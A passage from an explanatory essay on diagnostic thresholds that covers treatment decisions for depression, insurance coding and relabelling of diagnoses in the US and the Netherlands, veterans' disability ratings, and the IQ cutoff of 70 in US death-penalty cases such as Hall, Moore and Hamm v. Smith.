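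Real benefits and harms, such as a year of reduced sex drive or a week off work, are much harder to put into numbers. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, think this is the main reason why few doctors use the method. They suggest that doctors instead work backwards from the probability of disease to how much worse failing to treat a sick patient must be than treating a healthy one to justify treatment. If the probability is 20%, it must be at least four times as bad, since 0.8/0.2 is 4.

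Nixon and colleagues give the example of a healthy woman whose urine test shows bacteria. She has about a 6% chance of developing symptoms, so antibiotics make sense only if leaving her untreated would be about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. They doubt it would be, and recommend waiting. A doctor and a depressed patient could weigh the harms of treating and not treating in the same way, without agreeing on a single number of points.

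### Withhold, test or treat

Doctors often have a third option, which is to find out more before deciding. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds this option by replacing the single threshold with two. Without testing, the doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold and treat if it is above the upper one. If the probability is between the two, the doctor should test and base the decision on the result.

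This works because a test has value only if it could change what the doctor does. A book from the National Academies Press gives the example of an exercise test that would put the probability of heart disease at 98% if abnormal and 76% if normal. A doctor who would treat at 76% anyway has nothing to gain from ordering it.

For depression, the further test is usually a proper interview. Suppose the interview gives the right answer for 90% of depressed people and 90% of others, and its time and discomfort reduce the patient's gain by half a point. With the drug from the earlier example, the interview then gives the highest average gain when the probability of depression is between about 8% and 77%. Below that range it is better not to treat, and above it, to treat without an interview. For self-help, the two thresholds are about 3% and 14%.

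The patient who has just screened positive on the PHQ-9 has a 39% chance of being depressed, which is between the two thresholds for the drug and above both thresholds for self-help. The doctor should therefore interview her before prescribing the drug but could give her the self-help workbook straight away. The interview is equally accurate in both cases, but it is worth doing over a wider range of probabilities for the drug because a mistake with the drug does more harm.

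### When the illness is a matter of degree

All of these calculations assume that a patient either has depression or doesn't. Nixon and colleagues acknowledge this simplification, which fits poorly with a condition that seems to vary by degree. If severity rises gradually, with no jump at the five-symptom threshold, a person with four symptoms may have nearly as much to gain from treatment as a person with five. The formula would still count the person with four symptoms as not having depression, and would count treating her only as a harm.

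Djulbegovic and colleagues also point out that the original formula keeps the probability of disease separate from the outcomes of treatment, but sometimes the outcome a treatment should prevent also defines the disease. Their main example is a patient who has had a blood clot and may have another. A second clot is both the new diagnosis and the event the drug is supposed to prevent, so a model that includes it in both the probability of disease and the outcomes of treatment counts it twice.

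Their solution is to take the disease as given and ask how much harm it would do without treatment. If a treatment removes a fixed proportion of that expected harm, the doctor should treat when the untreated harm is greater than the harm of the treatment divided by that proportion. Depression is not one of their examples, but it seems to fit, because low mood and poor sleep define the illness and are also what the patient wants to be rid of. If self-help and a drug would each remove a quarter of a patient's burden, but self-help does her 1 point of harm and the drug 5, then self-help is worthwhile once her burden exceeds 4 points, and the drug once it exceeds 20.

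There are still two thresholds, but each is now a level of severity instead of a probability, which suits a graded condition better. The reasoning works only if a treatment does more for people who are more severely ill, which no formula can establish.

### Do antidepressants help more in severe depression?

Fournier, DeRubeis and colleagues (2010), in *Antidepressant Drug Effects and Depression Severity*, looked for such a pattern in six trials with 718 patients, who took either a placebo or an antidepressant (imipramine or paroxetine). Many antidepressant trials admit only fairly ill patients, or give everyone a placebo at the start and drop those who improve. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, Fournier and colleagues chose trials that had skipped this placebo stage and admitted patients with a broad range of severity.

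All six trials used the Hamilton scale, on which a clinician rates the patient's symptoms. Among patients who started below 23, the drug's advantage over placebo was less than 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call small at best. The advantage grew with severity, and at a starting score of 25 it reached 3 points on the scale, the difference that NICE then counted as clinically significant. Skyscape, a publisher of medical references, downgraded this evidence because the trials had still excluded patients with very low scores.

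*Effective management of depression in primary care* reports the number needed to treat, which is how many patients must take the drug for one more to get better than would have on placebo. It was 16 for mild to moderate depression, 11 for severe and 4 for very severe. A number of 16 is a gain of about 6 percentage points, so if 47% of patients recovered on placebo, about 53% would recover on the drug.

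Fournier and colleagues concluded that the true effect of antidepressants was "nonexistent to negligible" in mild, moderate and even severe depression, as *Caution Urged in Interpreting Antidepressant Efficacy Data* reported in Psychiatric News. The American Psychiatric Association classes a Hamilton score of 20 as severe, but NICE classes it as moderate. A British doctor who read that antidepressants barely work in severe depression could therefore easily have thought the finding covered much sicker patients than it did.

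Later and larger analyses have mostly not found the steep rise. *Guidelines for the pharmacological acute treatment of major depression* reviewed 11 analyses of individual patients' data and found that most, especially the newer and bigger ones, put the drugs' advantage below 3 points even in severe depression. The review describes Fournier's finding as refuted. In *No role for initial severity on the efficacy of antidepressants*, Fountoulakis, Veroniki and colleagues (2013) used other methods to reanalyse an older set of trials that had seemed to support Fournier, and found that starting severity played no role in how well the drugs worked.

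The records that drug companies submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration between 1979 and 2016 cover 73,388 patients in 232 trials, about a hundred times as many patients as Fournier's trials. On average, patients improved by 9.8 Hamilton points on a drug and 8.0 on placebo. The drugs' advantage rose slowly with severity, from 1.1 points in patients with a starting score of 16 to 2.5 points in those with a starting score near 30.

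So Fournier and colleagues were probably right that the advantage of antidepressants grows with severity, but wrong about how much. In these records the advantage is around 7 or 8% of the starting score at both ends of the range, close to the fixed proportion assumed in Djulbegovic and colleagues' formula. But it grows too gradually to suggest an obvious cutoff for treatment. It also never reaches 3 points within the usual range of severity, so anyone who insists on that standard would have to conclude that antidepressants are not worth prescribing to anybody.

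That conclusion depends on averages, which may be misleading. In the same records, the best-fitting statistical model divided patients into three overlapping groups by how much they improved. About 25% of those on a drug were in the group with the largest improvement (16 points on average), compared with about 10% of those on placebo. If the model is right, the small average benefit could come from a large benefit for roughly one patient in seven and little for the rest. The starting score is a poor guide to which patients would benefit greatly.

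### NICE's two levels of severity

NICE's 2022 guideline on depression in adults nevertheless draws a severity line, at a score of 16 on the PHQ-9. It merges the traditional four levels into two. "Less severe" depression covers mild depression and symptoms that fall short of the diagnosis, and "more severe" covers moderate and severe depression.

The line changes which treatments a doctor suggests first. For less severe depression, NICE puts guided self-help first on its list of treatments and advises doctors not to offer antidepressants routinely as a first treatment unless the patient prefers them. For more severe depression, it lists an antidepressant combined with individual cognitive behavioural therapy first. This is a talking treatment that works on habits of thought and behaviour. Patients in either group can choose a treatment lower on their list.

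This split can make sense even if the benefit of antidepressants barely depends on severity, although some researchers have said that guidelines of this kind should be reconsidered. NICE was comparing treatments with one another, not only antidepressants with placebo. A patient who scores 8 can usually try a workbook for a few weeks first, but one who scores 22 has more to lose if the workbook fails, and so has more reason to start with something stronger, even if the drug would help both patients about equally.

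NICE also placed its line where the recommended treatment changes, as a decision threshold requires. The line for diagnosis falls inside the less severe group, and people on both sides of it get the same list of treatments. Scores of 15 and 16 are still in a grey zone, since a week of bad sleep could move a patient from one to the other.

### People just below the line

People with some symptoms of depression but fewer than five are often said to have minor or subthreshold depression, though their symptoms are not always minor. *A Descriptive Analysis of Minor Depression* reports that the most common symptoms among them in a large American community survey included recurrent thoughts of death, insomnia, constant tiredness and feelings of worthlessness. Low mood and gloomy thinking seem to be common at every level of severity, whereas thoughts of suicide and physical slowing become common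 only among the most severely depressed.

The same article describes a study of twins in Virginia, in which people with five or more symptoms were no more likely to be depressed a year later than people with three or four. The fifth symptom therefore didn't help predict later depression in this study. This doesn't show that both groups should have the same treatment, because a person can have a poor outlook and still benefit little from a drug.

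Evidence on that point is thin because the trials mostly didn't include these people. Fewer than 2% of participants in the trials submitted to the Food and Drug Administration started with a Hamilton score of 13 or less, the range that NICE regards as below the threshold for depression. Doctors know far more about what antidepressants do for people who meet the criteria, partly because people had to meet them to enter the trials.

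The care people get when they fall below the diagnostic threshold depends on where they live and whom they see. Under NICE's guideline, they can have guided self-help or another treatment for less severe depression. An American clinician who wants to treat someone with four symptoms will often record an "unspecified" depressive disorder. Aftab writes in *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* that clinicians use such labels so frequently because the manual has no name for much of what they see. He adds that its criteria seem more conservative to him the longer he practises. He wants the next edition to drop the word "unspecified" from its broad headings, so that patients who fit only a broad heading are no longer treated as second-class cases.

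## Insurance and benefits: the diagnosis as a condition of payment

An American clinician may record an "unspecified" depressive disorder for a patient with four symptoms partly because the insurer won't pay without a diagnostic code. The label provides that code but conveys little about the patient.

### How an American insurance claim works

A therapist in the United States who bills a patient's insurer for 45 minutes of psychotherapy enters one code for the service and an ICD code for the condition she treated. In the US version of the ICD's tenth edition, F32.1 means a single, moderate episode of major depression, and F32.A means depression that the clinician has not specified further.

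The insurer checks whether the plan covers this service for this diagnosis. The ICD also has codes for life problems, such as trouble in a marriage, but many plans won't pay for therapy if one of these is the only code on the claim.

The insurer next considers medical necessity, which means roughly that the treatment is reasonable for this patient's illness. For a single session, the insurer may check only whether the two codes fit together. For a hospital stay or a long course of therapy, a reviewer may ask how ill the patient is and request the therapist's notes.

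Severity therefore matters mostly at the second check, which a patient without an acceptable code never reaches. She has no claim, however unwell she is, though she can pay for the session herself. A patient with an acceptable code can still fail the second check.

Kecmanovic lists the fit with reimbursement among the advantages of diagnostic categories. An insurer with millions of claims needs something it can check cheaply. The arrangement is weak because the clinician who makes the diagnosis is often the one paid if the insurer accepts it.

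### Doctors who recorded something other than depression

The best-known evidence that payment changes diagnoses is *The deliberate misdiagnosis of major depression in primary care* (Rost and colleagues, 1994), a survey of 444 American primary care doctors. Half of the doctors (50.3%) reported that, over two weeks, they had recorded a different code for at least one patient they recognised as meeting the criteria for major depression. Overall, the doctors recorded a different code for 31% of the depressed patients.

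These doctors were hiding a real mental disorder. At the time, a diagnosis of depression could put a patient's reimbursement and other benefits at risk, so a doctor might write something like "fatigue" instead. The patient still got treatment, but anyone who later used the claims to count cases of depression would have counted too few.

Payment explains only part of the 31%. The doctors' most common reasons included both trouble with reimbursement and uncertainty about the diagnosis, and a doctor who writes "fatigue" because she isn't sure about depression is being cautious rather than deceptive. The survey relied on doctors' own reports, and about 30% of the eligible doctors did not complete it. The figure is also a poor guide to what doctors do now, because the survey is old and a 2008 law weakened the financial motive by stopping many employers' health plans from limiting mental health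 care more tightly than other medical care.

A later experiment isolated the effect of payment better. Kielbasa, Pomerantz and colleagues (2004), in *How Does Clients' Method of Payment Influence Psychologists' Diagnostic Decisions?*, sent psychologists in private practice descriptions of fictitious clients with symptoms of depression or anxiety. Some psychologists read that the client would pay through an insurer's managed-care plan, and others that the client would pay out of pocket. The psychologists were much more likely to give a diagnosis when the insurer was paying. Since the symptoms were the same, payment must have made the difference, at least in these written cases. Rost's doctors had avoided a diagnosis while these psychologists leaned towards one, but both groups moved towards whatever the insurer would pay for.

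### The Netherlands stops paying for adjustment disorder

In January 2012, Dutch basic insurance stopped covering treatment for adjustment disorder. Clinicians use this diagnosis for people who react badly to a stressful event, such as a divorce or losing a job, but do not meet the criteria for another disorder. The CVZ, the board that advised the Dutch government on what basic insurance should cover, had found that the cost and volume of mental health care had risen more than expected since basic insurance began covering it in 2008.

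Many patients with adjustment disorder are only a symptom or two short of depression, so a psychologist who wanted to keep treating them could have diagnosed depression by stretching the criteria slightly. Magnée, Verhaak and Boxem (2014), in *Verschuivingen van de tweedelijns geestelijke gezondheidszorg naar de eerstelijn*, counted patients by diagnosis before and after the change. The table gives their figures per 1,000 Dutch residents.

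| Setting and diagnosis | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primary-care psychologists: adjustment disorder | 3.63 | 4.24 | 3.32 | 0.92 |
| Primary-care psychologists: anxiety disorder | 2.40 | 2.72 | 3.44 | 4.21 |
| Primary-care psychologists: mood disorder | 3.05 | 3.58 | 4.61 | 5.70 |
| Primary-care psychologists: all patients with a disorder | 12.73 | 14.62 | 16.08 | 15.72 |
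| Mental health institutions: adjustment disorder | 4.24 | 4.32 | 3.96 | 1.12 |
| Mental health institutions: anxiety disorder | 4.27 | 4.44 | 4.43 | 4.55 |
| Mental health institutions: depressive disorder | 6.41 | 6.36 | 6.23 | 6.41 |
| Mental health institutions: all patients with a disorder | 40.80 | 42.09 | 41.44 | 37.99 |

Diagnoses of adjustment disorder fell in both settings to about a quarter of their 2009 level. The exclusion almost certainly changed what clinicians recorded, whom they treated, or both, because people's ability to cope with events such as divorce did not suddenly improve in 2012.

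The number of patients who got a new label is much harder to estimate. Between 2011 and 2012, the number of patients seeing primary-care psychologists for adjustment disorder fell by 2.40 per 1,000 residents, while the number seeing them for anxiety or mood disorders rose by 1.86. If all of those extra patients had been relabelled, they would account for about three-quarters of the drop. But the number with anxiety or mood disorders had already risen by 1.75 the year before, when insurance still covered adjustment disorder. If that rise continued at the same rate, relabelling explains almost none of the drop.

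There is also some evidence against the innocent explanation. The psychologists' total number of patients grew strongly in 2011 and then fell slightly in 2012, so one might have expected the growth in anxiety and mood disorders to slow as well, but it didn't.

At the institutions, by contrast, the number of patients with adjustment disorder fell by 2.84 per 1,000 residents, while the number with anxiety or depression rose by only 0.30. The total number of patients fell by 3.45 per 1,000. Most of the missing patients seem to have left or never come.

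In the same year, the government also made patients pay more of the cost themselves, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. *Association of Cost Sharing With Mental Health Care Use* found that the number of new treatment records for adults immediately fell by 13.4%. Some people may also have gone to their family doctor instead. The number of patients who saw a mental health nurse at a doctor's practice rose from 4.15 to 4.99 per 1,000 between 2011 and 2012.

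Magnée and colleagues call relabelling possible in one part of their report and probable in another. "Possible" seems more accurate, because their figures are yearly totals, which can't show how many patients changed diagnosis and how many went without treatment. Only a study that followed individual patients from 2011 into 2012 could show that.

### Burn-out under another name

In April 2012 a Dutch opposition member of parliament asked the health minister whether drawing a line between mere complaints and illness would lead to more severe diagnoses. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de minister van Volksgezondheid* (2012), the minister replied that professionals must make sure that patients who don't meet the criteria don't get the diagnosis, and that unlawful claims are an economic offence. She also reported that 30% of primary-care psychologists' patients had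 no DSM classification, one of her reasons for wanting a clearer limit. From 2013, treatments would be sorted into red (uninsured) and green (insured).

The evidence of relabelling is firmer for burn-out, which Dutch basic insurance does not cover either. GGZ Totaal's *Behandelaars vermijden diagnose burn-out om behandeling alsnog vergoed te krijgen* reports that the investigative programme Pointer approached about twenty large and small institutions, which said basic insurance would pay for burn-out treatment. Psychologists often recorded the burn-out as something else, such as an anxiety disorder. One practice claimed tens of thousands of euros for treatment in a luxury hotel.

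The institutions described the practice themselves, which is good evidence that it exists, but a journalist's sample of twenty can't show how common it is. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Hijink (SP) aan de Minister van Volksgezondheid* (2021), a later minister called the practice unacceptable and said it was, at the very least, claiming payment unlawfully. She added that the Dutch healthcare regulator had already fined someone for it.

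When asked why insurance didn't cover burn-out, the minister replied that burn-out is not a disorder and that she saw no reason to reconsider. Her answer did not depend on how ill the patients were. Vinkers (2025), in an essay for a Dutch psychiatric journal, argues that people with burn-out often suffer so much and function so badly that their complaints belong within psychiatry. If he is right, some of the psychologists were giving a false reason for treating people who did need treatment, though this doesn't excuse the hotel.

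The Dutch rules are less harsh than they look, because a patient can see a family doctor or the practice's mental health nurse without having a disorder. In 2013 the insurance board even advised the government to keep paying for short courses at the doctor's practice for people at high risk of depression. It makes sense to require a diagnosis only for the more expensive care, just as it makes sense to set a lower threshold for a self-help workbook than for a drug, because mistakenly providing the lesser treatment has smaller consequences.

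Someone still has to decide which labels count as a disorder. When the DSM-5 arrived, the Dutch authorities planned to exclude nearly all "other specified" disorders, the labels for patients who are clearly unwell but fit no named diagnosis. Only those related to schizophrenia would have qualified. Providers and a patients' organisation objected, and the authorities gave way.

### The borderline pattern in ICD-11

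Just as clinicians can choose a different label for one patient, the people who write a classification can choose its labels with payment in mind. Something like this happened with personality disorders in ICD-11, which took effect in 2022.

WHO's working group, led by the British psychiatrist Peter Tyrer, wanted to drop the old types of personality disorder, such as paranoid and borderline. A clinician would decide whether the patient had a personality disorder, rate it as mild, moderate or severe, and could then describe it with five traits, such as detachment or a tendency to negative emotions. Patients with milder problems would have a "personality difficulty", which ICD-11 does not count as a mental disorder. This was a bigger change than the hybrid model that the American Psychiatric Association's trustees had rejected in 2012.

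Specialists in personality disorder objected, most of all to losing the diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, a pattern of unstable moods and relationships, impulsiveness and often self-harm. Herpertz, Huprich and colleagues (2017) set out the case in *The Challenge of Transforming the Diagnostic System of Personality Disorders*. Researchers had tested the main psychotherapies on people with this diagnosis, and treatment guidelines referred to it. The critics feared that patients could lose access to effective treatment if the name was dropped. WHO compromised by letting clinicians add a "borderline pattern" to the severity rating, using a list of features very close to the DSM's criteria.

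Tyrer and his colleagues thought this a mistake. Their 2019 history of the new system, *The Development of the ICD-11 Classification of Personality Disorders*, is subtitled "An Amalgam of Science, Pragmatism, and Politics". They object on scientific grounds that borderline features do not form a distinct trait like the other five and largely overlap with severity, so a clinician who has rated a patient's disorder as severe learns little more by adding the label. Many patients also find the label stigmatising, and clinicians have less reason to learn the new system while the old category is available.

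Both sides can be right. The borderline pattern may add little to a description of the patient and still be what gets her into a specialist programme. The critics' fear was reasonable, since some American payers had stopped covering psychiatric treatment for Rett syndrome after it left the DSM, but it was untested. Nobody had removed the borderline diagnosis and watched what happened to patients, and after the compromise nobody could. Researchers can still partly test the fear in countries that adopt ICD-11. If patients with equally severe disorders get less treatment when their clinician leaves out the borderline pattern, that would support the critics, provided researchers can rule out that clinicians add the pattern mainly for patients who seem suited to specialist treatment.

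### Sending the insurer a code for a HiTOP profile

HiTOP has the same problem to a greater degree. In much of the world, funding depends on ICD diagnosis codes (Farías Venegas, Varela Espinoza and colleagues, 2025, *New Developments in Psychiatric Classification*), so a clinician who described a patient only as very high on distress and moderately high on detachment could not bill for the treatment.

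The HiTOP developers' group for clinical use therefore produced a tool, free on request, that matches HiTOP's dimensions to ICD codes. A clinician can assess and treat a patient using the patient's HiTOP profile, then look up a code that fits the profile and put it on the claim.

It is sensible for the patient's record to keep the scores while the insurer gets the short answer that its software requires. Clinicians already treat the official manuals in much this way. In surveys, most say they use the manuals for administration and billing even when they are dissatisfied with them.

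The link doesn't change the threshold, though. A patient with moderate scores on several dimensions may not meet the criteria for any disorder, and the clinician then faces the same temptation as the Dutch psychologists. The insurer also still can't see how far above the threshold a patient is unless it asks. To change that, the insurer would have to base payment on severity.

### Veterans' disability ratings

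The US Department of Veterans Affairs does this for veterans whose disability is connected to their service. Its rating schedule uses one scale for nearly all mental disorders, including PTSD, depression and schizophrenia. The scale measures how far the symptoms interfere with work and social life. The payments below are the 2026 rates for a veteran without dependants.

| Rating | Effect on work and social life, in brief | Monthly payment |
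| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | A diagnosis, but no interference and no need for continuous medication | none |
| 10% | Mild symptoms that matter only under heavy stress, or that medication controls | about $180 |
| 30% | Occasional drops in efficiency and spells of being unable to do the job | about $552 |
| 50% | Reduced reliability and productivity | about $1,133 |
| 70% | Deficiencies in most areas, such as work, family relations and judgement | about $1,808 |
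| 100% | Total impairment | about $3,939 |

A veteran needs a diagnosis that conforms to the DSM before the department applies this scale. With a few exceptions, a veteran with severe symptoms but no diagnosis gets no compensation. Congress made one exception for Gulf War veterans, who can receive compensation for some chronic symptoms that doctors cannot explain. The type of diagnosis can affect whether the department accepts that the condition is connected to military service, but after that it hardly affects the amount.

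Grading the payment removes much of the pressure on doctors to diagnose borderline cases. A veteran who only just qualifies for a diagnosis and functions well gets a 0% rating, which brings no monthly payment but does give access to free treatment for the condition. A doctor who stretched the criteria for such a patient would gain him little money.

The pressure moves to the steps between ratings instead. Going from 70% to 100% adds more than $2,100 a month, and it depends on whether an official judges a veteran's impairment to be total or only present in most areas of life. Two careful officials could easily disagree about that. Every step has borderline cases, and a veteran near one has a reason to describe a bad week instead of an average one. This incentive is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that veterans exaggerate.

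In 2022 the department proposed a new formula that would score veterans on five areas of functioning, such as relationships and self-care. It would also replace the 0% rating with a minimum of 10% for everyone with a qualifying diagnosis. The measurement would become more dimensional, but the diagnosis alone would be worth about $180 a month, even to a veteran whose symptoms did not interfere with his life.

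## The death penalty and the IQ line of 70

A court deciding whether a state may execute a prisoner must answer yes or no, whereas the Department of Veterans Affairs can pay a veteran more as his impairment grows. In the United States, the court's answer may depend on whether the prisoner has an intellectual disability, which has no sharp boundary with ordinary low ability.

Under a 1989 Supreme Court ruling, American juries in death penalty cases could treat a defendant's limited intelligence as a matter of degree, weighing it against everything else they knew about him and his crime. Daryl Atkins, whom Virginia had sentenced to death for murdering an airman, argued that juries could not reliably identify the people whose disability made them less to blame. At his own trial, one psychologist had testified that his IQ was 59, and another that his intelligence was at least average. In *Atkins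 v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court replaced this weighing with a ban on executing anyone with an intellectual disability.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) summarises the court's reasons for the ban. Retribution should match blame, and a person with a reduced ability to reason is less to blame. Deterrence works on people who think about consequences before they act, and people with an intellectual disability are less able to do this. Both reasons apply by degrees, since a man with an IQ of 69 is hardly less to blame than a man with an IQ of 72, but the ban either covers a person or doesn't. The court left each state to work out who qualifies.

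### The definition and the error in an IQ score

States mostly follow the medical definition, which has three parts:

1. Intellectual functioning well below average, which psychologists measure mainly with IQ tests.
2. Serious deficits in adaptive functioning, meaning the skills of everyday life, such as communicating, looking after oneself and working.
3. Onset during childhood, usually before the age of 18.

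Test makers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is about 15. The usual line for the first part is two standard deviations below average, which is 70. About 2.3% of people score below it. Nothing changes in a person's mind at 70, and the main American professional association for the field changed the line from "70 or below" to roughly 70 to 75 in 1992, then back to about 70 in 2002. A line at 75 would take in about 4.8% of people, more than twice as many.

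A person who takes an IQ test twice rarely gets the same score. Health, practice, the examiner's manner and lucky guesses all make a difference. Psychologists call the average that someone would get over a long run of independent sittings the person's "true" IQ, and the standard error of measurement describes how far single scores typically stray from it. (The standard deviation describes how people differ from one another, whereas the standard error describes how one person's scores differ from sitting to sitting.)

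Suppose a test has a standard error of 2.5 points and someone scores 71. One standard error either way gives a range of 68.5 to 73.5, which psychologists report with 68% confidence. Two standard errors give a range of 66 to 76, with 95% confidence. Both ranges extend below and above 70, so the score doesn't settle which side of the line the person is on.

### Freddie Lee Hall's score of 71

Florida's courts ignored this range. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Freddie Lee Hall, who had murdered a pregnant woman with an accomplice in 1978. Over 40 years, Hall had taken nine IQ tests, with scores from 60 to 80. A judge excluded the two scores below 70 for evidentiary reasons, which left seven between 71 and 80. Hall's teachers had repeatedly described him as intellectually disabled, and his siblings remembered that he walked and talked late. Under Florida's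 reading of its law, none of this evidence could help him unless he first produced a score of 70 or below.

The Supreme Court struck down the Florida rule by five votes to four. "Intellectual disability is a condition, not a number," Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority. The court did not decide whether Hall was disabled. It held that a defendant whose score is above 70 but within the test's margin of error must be able to present other evidence, including evidence about his adaptive functioning. This is similar to how doctors use Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds to decide when to test before treating.

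Justice Samuel Alito objected in his dissent on burden-of-proof grounds. A state may require a defendant to show that he is more likely than not to be disabled. If he scores 72 on a test with a standard error of 2, Alito reckoned, there is only about a 17% chance that his true IQ is 70 or below. If he scores 74, the chance is about 2.5%. Alito saw no reason to let a claim continue on such small chances. The majority's rule, however, only lets the defendant bring more evidence, and he still has to prove his case. Whether that extra evidence bears on his IQ at all is a harder question, which came up again twelve years later.

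Alito also thought that Florida already allowed for error, since a defendant could take as many tests as he liked. He pointed out that professional associations write their definitions for other decisions, such as who should receive social services. Adaptive functioning may matter more for those decisions than it does to a court judging whether a man could foresee the consequences of a murder. This is a fair point about any borrowed threshold, but Florida's threshold was borrowed too. The state took the line of 70 from clinicians without their margin of error, rather than working out its own line from the purposes of punishment.

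### What *Moore v. Texas* added

The prisoner in *Moore v. Texas* (2017), Bobby Moore, had an IQ score of 74, with a range of 69 to 79. The Texas court had set aside the lower end of the range. It reasoned that his true IQ was probably in the upper part because he may have been depressed when he took the test and, facing execution, had a motive to do badly.

The Supreme Court rejected this, holding that other possible sources of error cannot narrow the range that comes from the test itself. Because the range reached 70, the Texas court had to consider Moore's adaptive functioning. The Supreme Court also criticised the Texas court's assessment of that functioning for dwelling on what Moore could do instead of what he couldn't, giving weight to his improvement in prison and relying on lay stereotypes of disability. When the Texas court again found that he was not intellectually disabled, the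 Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that he was.

### Joseph Smith's five scores

In both cases the prisoner had several scores, but the court did not say how to combine them. The U.S. Supreme Court was supposed to answer that question in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026). Joseph Clifton Smith murdered Durk Van Dam during a robbery in Alabama in 1997. Alabama's highest court defines the first part of the test as an IQ of 70 or below, which the defendant has to prove.

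Smith never scored 70 or below. He scored 75 and 74 on two tests at school, where he was in a class of pupils then labelled "educable mentally retarded". He scored 72 in 1998, around the time of his trial. Years later, he scored 78 on a test given by his own side's expert and 74 on one given by the state's expert. He is unlikely to have faked the later scores, because he had scored about the same at school, long before he had any reason to do badly.

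The opinions report error ranges for three of the scores: 69–75 for the 72, 70–79 for the state's 74, and 72–83 for the 78. The first range extends one standard error (3 points) either way, while the other two are 95% ranges. At about 95%, the range for the 72 would be 66–78. The confidence level also matters for the state's 74, whose range includes 70 at 95% (70–79) but not at 90% (71–78). The court has never said which level judges should use.

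### Combining five scores into one

Alabama suggested that a court could combine scores by taking the average, the median (the middle score), the highest score, the overlap between the error ranges, or a composite.

A composite is a single IQ score based on all the tests together. It lies further from 100 than the average of the individual scores because the tests don't agree perfectly. Most people who do very badly on one test do somewhat better on others, so doing very badly on all five is rarer than doing equally badly on one. The composite for someone who does very badly on all five is therefore lower, to match how rare that result is.

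No expert in the case calculated a composite, so any figure depends on an assumption about how closely Smith's tests correlate. Suppose that every pair has a correlation of 0.8. Smith's scores are 25, 26, 28, 22 and 26 points below 100, or 127 points in total. For *n* tests with a correlation of *r* between each pair, the standard deviation of the total is

15 × √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*).

With five tests and a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the total is 15 × √21, or about 68.7. Smith's total is 127 points below average, which is 127/68.7, or about 1.85, standard deviations. This corresponds to a composite IQ of 100 − 1.85 × 15, or about 72.3. About 3.2% of people would have a composite that low, while about 4.5% would score 74.6 or below on a single test.

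A composite also has a smaller standard error than a single test, because errors on different tests partly cancel. If each of the five tests has a standard error of 3 points and the errors are independent, the composite has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The table shows each method's result, with the 95% range for the composites.

| Method | Result for Smith |
| --- | --- |
| Highest score | 78 |
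| Average | 74.6 |
| Median | 74 |
| Overlap of the three reported ranges | 72–75 |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.9 | 73.5 (70.7–76.3) |
| Composite, if they correlate at 0.8 | 72.3 (69.4–75.2) |
| Composite, if they correlate at 0.7 | 70.9 (67.8–73.9) |
| Lower end of the range for the lowest score | 69 |

Most of the methods put Smith above 70, but the composite is less conclusive. Alito, who dissented again in Smith's case, called it a mathematically rigorous method and wrote that courts may reject a claim unless the composite's range reaches 70 or below. A court could reject Smith's claim at a correlation of 0.9 but not at 0.8. Alito's second choice is the median, provided that the 95% ranges overlap, which would let a court reject the claim straight away, so two methods he considers reasonable can give opposite answers for the same man.

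The first and last rows of the table are flawed in a different way, because the result depends on how many tests someone has taken. If tests have a standard error of 3 points, a man with a true IQ of 67 has about a 16% chance of scoring above 70 on one test, but about a 58% chance of doing so at least once in five. If only the highest score counted, taking more tests could only hurt him. Counting only the lower end of the lowest score's range has the reverse effect. A man with a true IQ of 76 has about a 16% chance that the one-standard-error range for a single score will reach 70, and about a 58% chance that at least one of five will.

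In 2023 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Alabama, seemed to adopt the lowest-score rule. Alito imagined a defendant who took a test every year at school and scored 100 five times, in the 90s five times, in the 80s once and 71 once. Under the lowest-score rule, a court could not reject the defendant's claim of intellectual disability based on the scores, even though the 71 is plainly a fluke.

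Alito also argued for giving more weight to higher scores. He reasoned that tiredness, anxiety or lack of effort can lower a score, while nothing makes a test overestimate intelligence. The second claim is too strong, because the majority in Hall's case had listed practice and lucky guessing among the sources of error. The professional association, by contrast, said in its brief that when all of a person's scores are far below 100, the true score may be even lower. Justice Sonia Sotomayor reports this as an effect of "regression to the mean", a term that usually describes the opposite tendency, but the conclusion resembles what happens with a composite score.

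### How the district court settled a close case

The federal trial judge used none of these methods. After a hearing with three experts, the district court called Smith's a "close case" in 2021, finding that his intelligence was somewhere between the low end of the borderline range and the high end of the range for disability. The court was not confident enough to throw out the 72 as an outlier or to ignore the standard error, so it turned to other evidence.

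That evidence included school records, testimony from Smith and his relatives, and further psychological tests. It described academic failure, social difficulties and trouble living independently. Smith had not kept a bank account, for example, and had difficulty buying groceries. But he could read at an eleventh-grade level, which his own expert admitted was inconsistent with intellectual disability. The state's expert thought the uneven pattern in Smith's test results suggested a learning disability instead. The court doubted part of this expert's testimony because he had contradicted it in other cases, and it acknowledged that the outcome depended largely on which expert it believed. It found that Smith met all three parts of the definition and could not be executed.

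The justices disagreed about what the evidence of Smith's daily life could be used to prove. It plainly bears on the second part of the definition. Alito objected that the court had also used it for the first part, to move Smith's IQ to the bottom of its range. In his view, *Moore* bars judges from raising an IQ estimate because the prisoner was depressed on the day of the test, so they also may not lower it because he has no bank account. Sotomayor replied that the court had accepted each score's full range and then judged Smith's intellectual functioning, which is broader than his IQ. The DSM says that IQ scores alone are not enough for a diagnosis, and an earlier printing of the current edition adds that someone who scores above 70 may function like a person with a lower score.

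Sotomayor's account is closer to how clinicians work, but Alito has identified a real problem. A person must meet all three parts of the definition, and the first part is less of a separate requirement if evidence for the second can also satisfy it. Trouble with everyday tasks is probably some evidence of low intelligence, since the two tend to go together. But the district court had no figure for how much this evidence should change its estimate of intelligence, so nobody can check whether the court changed the estimate by the right amount.

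### The dismissal of 21 May 2026

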